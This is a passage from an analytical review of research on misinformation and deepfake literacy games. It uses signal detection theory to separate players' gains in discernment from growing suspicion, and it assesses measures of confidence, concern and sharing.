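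Researchers measuring sharing would also need to record why people passed a chart on. Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024), in *'Yeah, this graph doesn't show that'*, found that posts with misleading charts drew more replies pointing out errors of interpretation than posts with accurate ones. A player who had learned to see through a chart might repost it with a correction, which would be scored as a failure if researchers only counted shares.

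## Do players tell real from fake better, or do they only grow more suspicious?

People who play misinformation games often become more inclined to call things fake. Researchers disagree about whether players also get better at telling fake from real, and some studies tested players in ways that can't settle the question.

Researchers can't tell skill from suspicion with a test that contains only fakes, because a player who calls everything fake scores 100%, the same as an expert. If half the items were real, that player would score 50%. Most players fall between these two extremes, so researchers need to work out how much of a change in their answers comes from ability and how much from suspicion.

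### Measuring ability and suspicion separately

Researchers can distinguish better detection from greater suspicion with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as a plane never misses one, but raises many false alarms. The theory therefore uses both the hit rate (H), which here is the share of fakes that someone calls fake, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of real items that they call fake.

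Signal detection theory assumes that every item looks fake to some degree, and that this impression follows one bell curve for real items and another for fakes. Fakes look more fake on average, but the two curves overlap. People call an item fake when the impression is stronger than some cut-off. If they lower the cut-off, they catch more fakes without getting better at telling real from fake, but they also call more real items fake.

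Two formulas separate the distance between the curves from the position of the cut-off:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who calls 84% of fakes and 16% of real items fake therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two apart. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c towards "fake".

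### What the deepfake game changed

*Bad News* and similar games deal with written news, but the same method works for images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, which compared a click-on-the-error game with written tips, reports the averages needed to estimate d′ and c. The estimates in the table were calculated from those averages and are not the researchers' analysis. In the main experiment, people who had no lesson judged 61.3% of deepfakes and 16.0% of real images to be fake. The corresponding z values, 0.29 and −0.99, give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.35.

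| Group | Deepfakes called fake (H) | Real images called fake (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment: no lesson | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Main experiment: game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Main experiment: text | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Main experiment: text with pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Repeat: no lesson | 68.5% | 16.7% | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Repeat: game | 77.7% | 25.2% | 1.43 | −0.05 |
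| Repeat: text | 79.8% | 22.3% | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Repeat: text with pictures | 81.1% | 16.9% | 1.84 | 0.04 |

In both experiments, the game group's d′, a measure of how well people tell real from fake, was almost the same as that of people who had no lesson. Players mostly said "fake" more often, about both deepfakes and real photographs. People who read either of the written lessons had a higher d′, especially those whose lesson included pictures.

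Bias also fell among people who read the text with pictures, but this doesn't necessarily mean they distrusted real photographs. In the repeat, they rejected about as many real images as the control group and caught far more deepfakes. The formula measures bias from the midpoint between the two curves, so c falls when deepfakes start to look more fake, even if real images look no different. Checking the false-alarm rate as well shows whether people are rejecting more real images. In the repeat, the game group's false-alarm rate rose by 8.5 percentage points while d′ stayed the same.

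These estimates are rough. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging could give somewhat different results, and each person judged only five real images. The published averages also give no margin of error for d′, so the game may have slightly improved or worsened players' ability to tell real from fake.

Total scores would have made greater suspicion look like better detection, because 10 of the 15 pictures in the test were deepfakes and anyone who said "fake" more often was likely to gain points. In the repeat study, the game group's averages work out at 11.5 correct answers out of 15, compared with 11.0 for the control group, although players were no better at telling real pictures from deepfakes.

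The game had no real photographs, which may have added to players' suspicion, although the text with pictures had none either. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which repeated lessons on the flaws in synthetic faces led people to call more faces synthetic. Chen and colleagues thought this was probably because the training included no real faces.

### The dispute over *Bad News*

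Researchers have far more data on text-based games. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five published studies with 17,867 participants in total. Four tested *Bad News*. The fifth tested *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about Covid-19 in which players spread falsehoods through fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. All but one had a comparison group that played *Tetris* or no game.

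Participants had rated news items on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could use a version of signal detection that uses every point on the scale. It measures discrimination as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Players got slightly better at telling real news from fake between the first test and the later ones (d = 0.17), but so did the comparison groups (d = 0.09), and the difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. Players also shifted towards rating everything as less believable. This shift was much larger than in the comparison groups (0.57 against 0.16), a statistically significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games made people more suspicious without making them better judges of news.

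The original studies reached more favourable conclusions partly because of how they treated true news. Two tested people on 18 false items and three true ones, then left the true ones out of the main analysis. Others treated a larger drop in ratings for false news than for true news as evidence that players had become better at telling the two apart.

Suspicion alone can produce that pattern. Suppose someone believes 93% of true stories and 50% of false ones, then becomes more suspicious and believes 84% and 31%. Belief has fallen by 19 points for false stories and only 9 for true ones, which looks like better judgement even though d′ stays at 1.5. Belief in true stories falls less because the person was already sure about most of them, and a small change in the cut-off mainly affects stories they were unsure about.

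The choice of headlines can have a similar effect. In the first large study of *Bad News*, by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, discrimination among 13,564 players rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the two true headlines were about major news events, and many players would have been certain about them. The researchers made up the three false headlines, so players had more reason to be unsure and more room to change their minds.

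### Tests by other researchers

Independent experiments have mostly supported the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes four parallel experiments by teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 353 participants rated 24 false tweets and eight true ones before and after playing either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. *Bad News* players' belief in the true tweets fell almost as much (d = 0.51) as their belief in the false ones (d = 0.58), and they did not get better at telling the two apart.

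Players became more doubtful even about true tweets that they had confidently rated as true. Their belief in these tweets fell more than their belief in the ones they had been unsure about, possibly because high ratings have more room to fall. Still, the drop shows that the game didn't only affect borderline cases. The experiments could easily have missed a small gain in skill. The researchers estimated that if the game had lowered belief in false tweets and left belief in true ones unchanged, they would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

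The clearest result in favour of *Bad News* came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues found a moderate improvement (d = 0.45) in how well 1,002 people told real headlines from fake ones. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the improvement may have occurred because the second set was easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested 150 Indian participants with the same headlines but reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Neither the participants' ability to tell real from fake nor their suspicion changed significantly.

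This weakens the Indian result but doesn't explain it. If the second set had been easier, the participants who saw the sets in the original order should have improved too, but they didn't. The headlines were older by then, and the participants came from an online panel instead of Indian universities. Each test also contained only two true headlines, so a participant's score depended heavily on their reaction to those particular two.

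A Swedish classroom study by Axelsson and colleagues found that 516 pupils' scores for telling true items from false ones rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues call the effect negligible because its standardised size was only 0.06. That seems too dismissive, since the pupils misranked 13 of every 100 pairs of true and false items before the game and nine afterwards. But the study had no comparison group, so something other than the game may have caused the improvement.

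### The developers' reply

The main reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, in which Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell real from fake, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall. They also used signal detection, so the criticism of average ratings doesn't apply to their result. Van der Linden, a co-author, is one of the creators of *Bad News*.

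Their analysis covers many more experiments than the critics' did, but the larger number is reassuring only if the experiments don't share a flaw. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford points out that the experiments all came from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise as manipulative, for example, players could learn to spot them without getting better at judging ordinary news. Stafford doesn't know of such a flaw, and the new analysis made him more inclined to think inoculation works.

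One earlier experiment gives some reason to worry about the headlines. When Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested 282 Americans on a larger set of true and false news that people had posted online, playing *Bad News* affected neither how well they told true from false nor how suspicious they were. Players may well learn to recognise the tactics, but this helps only if the tactics are more common in false news than in true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a study that found highly polarised coverage of Covid-19 in reputable American newspapers. A player who notices polarising language in an accurate article may conclude that the article is false.

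The two sides could test this by agreeing on a large set of real headlines and having a laboratory outside both groups run the experiment. The evidence so far suggests that *Bad News* can help players tell real from fake on some sets of headlines, but not that it does so reliably. There is even less evidence about games with images.

### Feedback on real and false items

The developers have also tried to make the games less likely to cause general distrust. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added an exercise to the end of the game. In their first experiment, players rated the reliability of headlines and chose which of the six tactics from *Bad News* each one used. They then learned whether each headline was real, whether they had rated it correctly, and which tactic it used, if any.

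In two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 participants, everyone played *Bad News* and some also did a feedback exercise. A week later, those who had done the exercise judged both false and real news more accurately than those who had only played the game. Since everyone played, the results show only the benefit of adding the exercise, which might work just as well alone.

Leder and colleagues also added exercises to the public versions of *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*. The improvement in these versions came mainly from better judgements of real news. The researchers could not assign these players to groups at random, so they compared people who played at different times. Differences between the players may therefore explain part of the result.

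The size of the benefit is also in doubt. Seabrooke and colleagues list signal-detection results for the *Bad News* players. In the largest group, of 2,558, discrimination improved by only 0.06 with the exercise and did not improve significantly without it, but the shift towards suspicion was 0.16 with the exercise and 0.35 without it. In another group, of 882, discrimination improved by 0.19 and players became slightly less suspicious. Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains in discrimination negligible, but an exercise that prevents some of the loss of trust in real news could still be worthwhile.

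A designer of image games could copy the idea by ending the game with a mix of real and AI-generated pictures and explaining each answer. The explanations may matter, since feedback without them had no measurable benefit in the deepfake experiment. But they may not be essential, because Seabrooke and colleagues mention another of their studies in which people became markedly better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones through inductive learning, picking up the differences from examples instead of rules.

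### A reminder that persuasion doesn't prove falsehood

Another way to avoid general distrust is to remind people that a claim can use manipulation tactics and still be true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted their methods of persuasion into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They turned the results into a short lesson. It isn't a game, but people practise identifying the methods in three claims and receive feedback. The full version adds the reminder that claims using these methods can still be true.

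The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to the full lesson, the lesson without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones from 1 to 7. An AI model had written the false claims.

Average belief in the true claims was almost the same in all five groups, between 5.08 and 5.09. Every lesson also passed an equivalence test, so the evidence that the lessons did no harm is stronger than any the deepfake experiment could provide.

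The evidence that people learned to judge claims better is weaker. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full lesson than with no lesson, but this difference was not statistically significant. On a secondary measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which was barely significant (p = 0.047). The benefit was clearer for claims about unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.80. For familiar topics, the gain was close to zero.

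People who took the lesson without the reminder believed the true claims just as much, so the reminder doesn't seem to explain the lack of cynicism. It made a clearer difference when Guo and colleagues gave the same lessons to AI models. After a lesson without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more doubtful of true claims and worse at separating them from false ones, but with the reminder it did much better than with no lesson. People may respond differently, but the reminder would add only a sentence or two to a game.

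### When extra suspicion is worth its cost

More suspicion can be useful if fakes are common enough. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 images are deepfakes, and that people judge them with the same error rates as in the repeat of the deepfake experiment. Someone without a lesson would catch 34 deepfakes and wrongly reject 158 real photographs. A player would catch 39 deepfakes, five more, but would reject 239 real photographs, 81 more.

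If half of the 1,000 images were deepfakes, the player would catch 46 more of them and reject about 42 more real photographs. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the extra suspicion does more good than harm only when almost half or more of the images are fake. People may also behave differently outside a test that has told them to expect fakes. Still, the example shows why it can be sensible to distrust pictures from an account that mostly posts fakes, but harmful to distrust everything in a news feed as much. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research showing that most people encounter far more true news than false.

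A test made up mostly of false items can also create suspicion that would be unwarranted elsewhere. Three quarters of the tweets in the experiments by Graham and colleagues were false, and the researchers note that participants' general distrust may have been justified. People who notice that most items are false have good reason to rate the next one lower. The mix of items can't explain all of the increase in suspicion, because *Go Viral!* players became more suspicious in a test with equal numbers of true and false items.

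Rejecting true information and believing false information are seldom equally harmful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the evidence for Covid-19 vaccines does more damage than believing that 5G masts cause the disease, because it leads people to refuse vaccination, while the 5G belief mostly leads to vandalism. Other falsehoods are more dangerous. Seabrooke and colleagues mention a wave of poisonings in Iran linked to the belief that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat Covid-19. The harm also depends on how people act on their doubt. Someone who waits for a second source before believing a dramatic picture loses little if it turns out to be real, unless it is an urgent warning.

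Suspicion may also do less harm with images than with written news. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people already doubt true news more than they believe false news, so a news game that makes them more suspicious adds to the more common mistake. But in the deepfake experiment, people who had no lesson accepted deepfakes more often than they rejected real photographs.

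## What do changes in players' confidence and concern tell us?

A player who becomes more suspicious of images may also feel surer of their own judgement, or more worried about being fooled. Researchers can ask about these feelings in a minute, whereas testing discernment requires a set of real and fake items. But the answers are hard to interpret, because confidence was often only loosely related to accuracy in experiments that measured both, and "concern" can mean anything from sensible caution to a belief that other people are gullible.

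### What players of *Euphorigen* and *The Galaxy* reported

Devasia and colleagues questioned 123 people at the University of Washington before and after an escape-room session. Their average age was 23, and each received a $40 gift card. The researchers sorted them into 61 fans, who followed celebrities or bands online, and 62 non-fans. About half of each group played *Euphorigen*, and the rest played *The Galaxy*, which has the same puzzles but a story about a pop group.

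The study was mainly about the stories. Right after the game, players answered questions about how absorbed they were in the story ("transportation") and how strongly they connected with a character ("identification"). They rated their enjoyment at the end of the session.

| Group | Players | Absorption (10 to 70) | Identification (6 to 42) | Enjoyment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fans, *Euphorigen* | 31 | 41.6 | 26.7 | 6.35 |
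| Fans, *Euphorigen* | 29 | 39.4 | 28.6 | 5.76 |
| Non-fans, *The Galaxy* | 31 | 33.4 | 24.2 | 5.78 |
| Fans, *The Galaxy* | 32 | 40.2 | 31.0 | 6.13 |

The clearest result is that *The Galaxy* did not absorb non-fans. One of them doubted that anyone would get so angry about a pop group. The evidence that fans preferred a story written for them is weaker. They were significantly more willing to recommend *The Galaxy* than *Euphorigen*, but its small advantages in absorption, identification and enjoyment could be due to chance. The paper's discussion section calls the differences in identification and enjoyment significant, but its results section does not. *Euphorigen*, the general story, therefore seems safer for a library with a mixed audience.

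Players who were already worried about sharing misinformation also became more absorbed in the games. The games may therefore appeal most to people who are already most convinced that misinformation matters.

To measure confidence and concern, the researchers had players rate four statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") at the start and end of the session. The statements were about:

- concern about the effect of misinformation on society
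- confidence in their own ability to identify misinformation
- concern about accidentally believing misinformation
- concern about accidentally sharing it

The researchers expected all four ratings to rise. Concern about society rose from 5.79 to 6.02 among the 63 people who played *The Galaxy*, and from 5.68 to 5.97 among the non-fans in that group. Fans' confidence rose from 4.51 to 4.78 across the two games. Concern about believing or sharing misinformation did not change significantly in any group.

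Even the statistically significant changes were small. The average rise of 0.23 points among the 63 players of *The Galaxy* would be the same if 14 or 15 of them had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their answers.

### How easily chance could produce these results

Devasia and colleagues tested each statement in eight overlapping groupings: the four groups in the table, the players of each game, all fans and all non-fans. Three of these 32 tests were significant. If the sessions had changed nothing and the tests were independent, about 1.6 would be significant on average, with roughly a one in five chance of three or more. But the tests weren't independent. Non-fans made up about half the players of *The Galaxy*, so the two results for concern about society are partly based on the same people's answers.

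The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change in only one direction and require weaker evidence to find it. These tests suit cases where a change in the other direction is impossible or irrelevant, but a player who has just fallen for a deepfake could easily lose confidence, which would matter. An ordinary two-tailed test would double the p-value for fans' confidence from 0.049 to about 0.10. The rise in concern among all players of *The Galaxy* would still be significant, at about 0.04, but not after a correction for 32 tests.

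High starting scores may have hidden some increases, because someone who answers 7 before the game can't answer higher afterwards. The researchers use this to explain why concern about believing misinformation, which started at 5.05, did not change. The explanation does not fit the overall pattern well. Concern about society started highest, at 5.79, but still rose in some groups, while concern about sharing started at only 4.71 and had the most room to rise.

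The study had no comparison group that didn't play, so even a real change might not have come from the game. Players answered the final questions after a debrief in which they discussed falsehoods they had once believed and the harm that sharing can do. That discussion might have raised their concern even without the game. Testing the game and the debrief together is reasonable, but a teacher who skips the debrief can't assume that the game alone would have the same effect.

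### When players guess what researchers want

Participants sometimes give the answers they think a researcher wants. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* traces this idea to the psychologist Martin Orne, who noticed that people in experiments tried to help science by being a "good subject". Psychologists call the cues that reveal a researcher's aims "demand characteristics".

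The escape-room sessions had many of these cues. A student might rate their concern about misinformation as 5, play a game about its dangers, and then hear one of the researchers explain what the game is for. When asked the same question again, the student may choose 6 out of politeness, without feeling any more concerned.

It is hard to know how much this matters. *The Game Within the Game*, an article about research on violent video games, cites a meta-analysis in which such effects varied widely between studies. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports tests in which revealing the hypothesis did not change how experienced online participants behaved. It adds that earlier studies found consistent effects only in small, in-person student samples and when the cues were especially strong. Campus sessions led by the researchers themselves are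 much closer to those conditions than to an online survey.

But politeness can't easily explain all the results. The debrief dealt directly with believing and sharing falsehoods, so students who wanted to please the researchers should have reported more concern about both.

### When the question changes its meaning

A game can also change how players interpret a question. One player rated their confidence at 5 out of 7 before the game, but said in the debrief, "I wasn't including deepfakes", which they did not think they could recognise.

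Suppose this player's confidence about written news then rises from 5 to 6, but they now also consider deepfakes when answering, and rate their confidence about those at only 2. They might answer 4 overall. The questionnaire would record a loss of confidence, although the player is more confident about written news and has a more realistic idea of what misinformation includes.

Psychologists call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, but said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed the standard by which people judged themselves. The same can happen with pain. Someone who rates their backache as 5 out of 10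 may rate the same backache as 3 after the much worse pain of a kidney stone.

Howard and colleagues proposed asking people after a course to rate how they had been before it, so that their before and after ratings use the same standard. In *Empowerment training to support service user involvement in mental health system strengthening*, researchers in Ethiopia used this method because they expected most trainees to know too little about the subject to rate their understanding before the training. Many escape-room players likewise had not known the typical signs of an AI-generated face.

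The method can exaggerate improvement. Vanier and colleagues point out that people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier ability as worse than it was. A player who enjoyed the game but learned nothing might remember their earlier confidence as 4 when it was 5, and so appear to have gained a point.

### Confidence and accuracy

Even a real rise in confidence is good only if players have also become more accurate. Otherwise they may stop checking things they should check. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who feels 70% sure of each answer and gets 70% of them right is well calibrated.

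Suppose a player starts out 70% sure on average and gets 60% of images right. If a game leaves them 80% sure and getting 80% right, their confidence now matches their accuracy. If a different game leaves them 80% sure but still getting 60% right, their overconfidence has doubled from 10 points to 20. A questionnaire about confidence alone would show the same 10-point gain for both games.

In the main experiment in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, participants' confidence was only weakly related to their skill. The correlation between their overall confidence and their accuracy was 0.12 for deepfakes and 0.16 for real images, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in confidence therefore accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in how well people recognised deepfakes.

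Each group's average confidence was no better a guide to which lesson worked best. The people who did the feedback exercise were the most confident, although they recognised the fewest deepfakes. The text with pictures, which worked best, ranked third for confidence. These differences in confidence could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that feedback makes people overconfident.

Other recent studies have found that people overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos, with feedback after each answer, and then judge the same videos again. The participants then did the same with a second collection of 40. Average confidence was 77.6% for the first collection and 76.7% for the second, about 12 and 13 points above average accuracy. More confident people tended to be more accurate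 on the first collection (r = 0.36), but confidence had no clear relationship with accuracy on the second (r = 0.09).

Participants in that study became more accurate in the second round, but they might have remembered some of the answers. Hashmi and colleagues also asked about confidence only once per collection, after both rounds. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether confidence changed between the rounds, or whether people felt surer about the answers they got right.

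Confidence ratings are much more informative when people give them after every item. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 young adults to judge whether 40 faces and 40 voices were real or AI-generated, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Half of the items were AI-generated. Participants judged 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices correctly, but their average confidence was almost the same for faces (3.74) and voices (3.79).

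The researchers also measured how well each person's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. A score of 0.5 means no insight, and 1 means that someone was always more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices, so people had a little insight into their judgements of faces and practically none into those of voices.

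In this study, people's confidence seemed to be more a personal habit than a judgment of their own skill. People who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too, and their confidence about faces accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their confidence about voices. Skill with faces accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices. If a game about faces makes players feel better at spotting fakes in general, they may also feel more confident at tasks it hasn't taught them.

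Training can raise both confidence and accuracy. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave 524 people a short video and practice questions about AI-generated faces. One group learned general clues, and the other learned the typical flaws of the generator whose images they would see in the test. Average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.41 to 3.78 after the specific training and from 3.49 to 3.57 after the general training, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy also improved more consistently after the specific training.

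Participants' opinions of the training were still too favourable. Almost 90% said it had improved their ability, but accuracy rose significantly in only 13 of the 20 combinations of generator, training and test format, and in one it fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. Five months later, people who had received the specific training were less confident than straight after it, but their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Measuring only confidence at follow-up would have made the training appear to be wearing off.

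### What *Bad News* did to confidence

According to *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), games can improve both confidence and calibration. An experiment with *Bad News* supports the claim about confidence but provides much weaker evidence about calibration.

In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned almost 200 people to play *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate the reliability of 18 made-up Twitter posts, each of which used a manipulation technique, and their confidence in each rating. Confidence rose by 0.22 points among *Bad News* players and fell by 0.06 among *Tetris* players, a moderate difference (d = 0.52). This is stronger evidence than any from the escape-room study, because the researchers had a comparison group and asked about each post separately.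 However, players of *Cat Park*, which also deals with misleading pictures, did not gain confidence.

Basol and colleagues stress that confidence increased significantly only among the 71% of *Bad News* players whose ratings had changed in the right direction. However, all 18 posts were misleading, so a player who had begun to distrust everything would also have counted as improved, and their growing confidence in that distrust would have looked like good calibration.

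It is also unclear whether the game affected the two kinds of player differently. Confidence changed by 0.31 points more with *Bad News* than with *Tetris* among people whose ratings had moved in the right direction, and by 0.14 points more among the rest. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects differed, because the second comparison included only 70 people and its result is compatible with a true difference as large as 0.39.

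The *Tetris* group's answers hardly changed, so the researchers argue that *Bad News* players were probably not just trying to please them. But *Tetris* players had no reason to think they should have become better at judging news, whereas *Bad News* players had spent 15 minutes learning about manipulation. A fairer comparison would be a game that is also presented as teaching people about fake news but leaves out the manipulation techniques.

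In inoculation theory, confidence is part of the defence because people who are sure of a belief resist attacks on it. This helps when the belief is true, but a player who is sure that a genuine photograph is fake may resist correction just as firmly.

### Caution, alarm and other people

More concern about misinformation can be useful. One escape-room player realised that they checked articles more carefully than pictures and tended to assume that a realistic picture was real. The game has helped if this concern leads them to look for a second source before believing a dramatic photograph.

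Concern can also turn into alarm or resignation. In the debriefs, one player described "deep skepticism" about everything they saw online, and another said they no longer cared about social media or news outlets because so much there was fake. Both could rate their concern as high as the player who had decided to check pictures. Several participants had already mostly given up social media, so the sessions can't have caused all of this distrust.

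The question about society has another problem, because people can be very concerned about misinformation and still think that only others fall for it. Before the game, participants were more concerned about its effect on society (5.79) than about believing it themselves (5.05) or sharing it (4.71). This order fits the third-person effect but doesn't prove it, since someone can reasonably consider a problem serious for a country and minor in their own life.

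If the deepfake twist had weakened that effect, as the designers intend, concern about believing and sharing misinformation should have risen. Only concern about society rose significantly, most clearly among non-fans who played *The Galaxy*. Devasia and colleagues suggest that these players discovered how harmful celebrity rumours can be. The players may also have concluded that pop fans are gullible.

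A lack of change is just as ambiguous. Players who have learned to check pictures have good reason to worry less about being fooled, while those who have just learned that deepfakes exist have good reason to worry more. If both are in the same group, their answers can cancel out. For the same reason, it is odd to expect confidence and fear of being fooled to rise together, unless the game teaches players to spot some fakes and shows them how many they would miss.

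### A more informative questionnaire

Researchers could learn much more by having players judge a mix of real and fake images, and of accurate and misleading charts. After each answer, players would say how likely they were to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers could then compare confidence with accuracy and check whether players felt less sure when they were wrong. The items would need to be new each time so that players couldn't rely on memory.

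The four general statements could remain, with more precise terms such as "AI-generated portraits" or "misleading chart titles" in place of "misinformation", so that players think of the same thing before and after the game. Questions about concern could separately cover concern for oneself, concern for other people, distress, and what the player would do about a suspicious picture. Guo and colleagues asked about stress separately from confidence and found that stress barely changed after the training.

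A control group could spend the same time on an unrelated escape room and answer the same questions. If half the players in each group answered before the debrief and half afterwards, researchers could see how much the discussion added. They should choose one main comparison in advance and use a two-tailed test. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 0.23 points would probably require hundreds of players in each group, so researchers could easily miss it in a study the size of the escape-room one.

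Players should also answer again several weeks later, when the excitement of the session has passed and nobody has just told them what the game was for. Testing their accuracy at the same time would show whether any remaining confidence was still justified.

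## Do players say they would share less false content?

In most trials that included the question, people who had just played a misinformation game said they were slightly less willing to share false posts than people who had not. Almost all of these games deal with written posts and headlines, so the trials don't show that games about deepfakes or misleading charts would have the same effect. The few results on sharing deepfake images are inconsistent, and there are no results on sharing for chart games.

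### How researchers ask about sharing

In *Breaking Harmony Square*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) used a design that several later trials copied. They randomly assigned 681 people to play either *Harmony Square* or *Tetris* for about ten minutes. Before and after playing, everyone rated how willing they were to share the same 16 misleading posts. Eight of the posts had circulated online, and the researchers had written the other eight. Each post used a technique that *Harmony Square* teaches, such as trolling or emotional language.

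On a seven-point scale, willingness to share the posts that had really circulated fell by 0.25 points among *Harmony Square* players and by 0.09 points among *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.16 points (effect size d = 0.28). The effect was almost the same for the invented posts (d = 0.27).

A 2023 trial of *Cat Park* repeated this experiment with 380 people. Players alter photographs to support a conspiracy theory, make memes, and look for signs of photo editing, such as duplicated objects. Willingness to share the misleading posts fell by 0.27 points among players and 0.04 in the *Tetris* group (d = 0.54). That effect size is about twice the one for *Harmony Square*, but the difference in points between players and the *Tetris* group is only about 1.4 times as large (0.23 against 0.16). People's answers varied less in the *Cat Park* trial, so the same difference in points produces a larger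 effect size.

*Cat Park* is the closest to an image game in this group, but its trial used the same 16 posts as the *Harmony Square* trial, so it can't show whether the lessons about altered pictures made any difference. Neither trial included true posts, so players may have become less willing to share posts of any kind.

### Why researchers need to ask about true posts

A trial in Jordan shows that asking only about false posts can be misleading. In *Find the Fake*, Dugas, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) recruited people through Facebook advertisements and taught them through a WhatsApp chatbot. The experiment was completed by 2,851 people.

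In the game, characters share messages, and the player decides whether each message is spreading misinformation. The chatbot then says whether the answer was right and awards stars and badges. The three rounds cover emotional language, false experts, and altered documents or images. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups:

- One group played a long version of the game, which mixed misleading messages with ordinary ones.
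- Another played a short version, which contained only misleading messages.
- A third group read three infographics with similar lessons.
- The placebo group read infographics about road safety.
- The control group went straight to the test.

Everyone then rated how likely they were to share two headlines about Covid-19, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 4 ("very likely"). One headline used a misleading tactic, either extreme emotion or a false expert, and the other did not. The trial therefore did not test whether people would share an altered picture.

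Sharing discernment is a person's willingness to share true items minus their willingness to share false ones. In the long-game group, average willingness to share was 2.61 for the ordinary headline and 1.74 for the misleading one, so sharing discernment was 0.87.

| Lesson | Ordinary headline | Misleading headline | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long game | 2.61 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| Short game | 2.35 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
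| Infographics | 2.51 | 1.96 | 0.55 |

Compared with the placebo group, people who played the short game were 0.33 standard deviations less willing to share the misleading headline, but they were also 0.26 less willing to share the ordinary one, and their sharing discernment was not significantly better. People who played the long game were 0.30 standard deviations less willing to share the misleading headline, and their willingness to share the ordinary one was almost the same as the placebo group's. If the researchers had asked only about the misleading headline, the short game would have looked slightly better than the long one.

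Dugas and colleagues tested two versions of a game to find out whether players need to see harmless messages as well as misleading ones. The results suggest that they do, which fits other evidence that practising only on fakes makes people more suspicious. However, the version with both kinds of message took a median of ten minutes and the other took seven, so the extra practice may explain part of the difference. Each person's score also depends on just two headlines.

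### Less sharing of false posts or more sharing of true ones?

In trials of *Bad Vaxx*, a game about vaccine misinformation, players became less willing to share false posts and more willing to share true ones. Both changes improve sharing discernment, but the change for true posts was larger.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials of the game with 2,326 Americans. Four characters represent the manipulation techniques, among them Dr. Forge, a fake expert, and Ann McDotal, who tells emotional stories. In the hero version, players try to defeat the characters. In the villain version, they become the characters' apprentice and help them spread misinformation.

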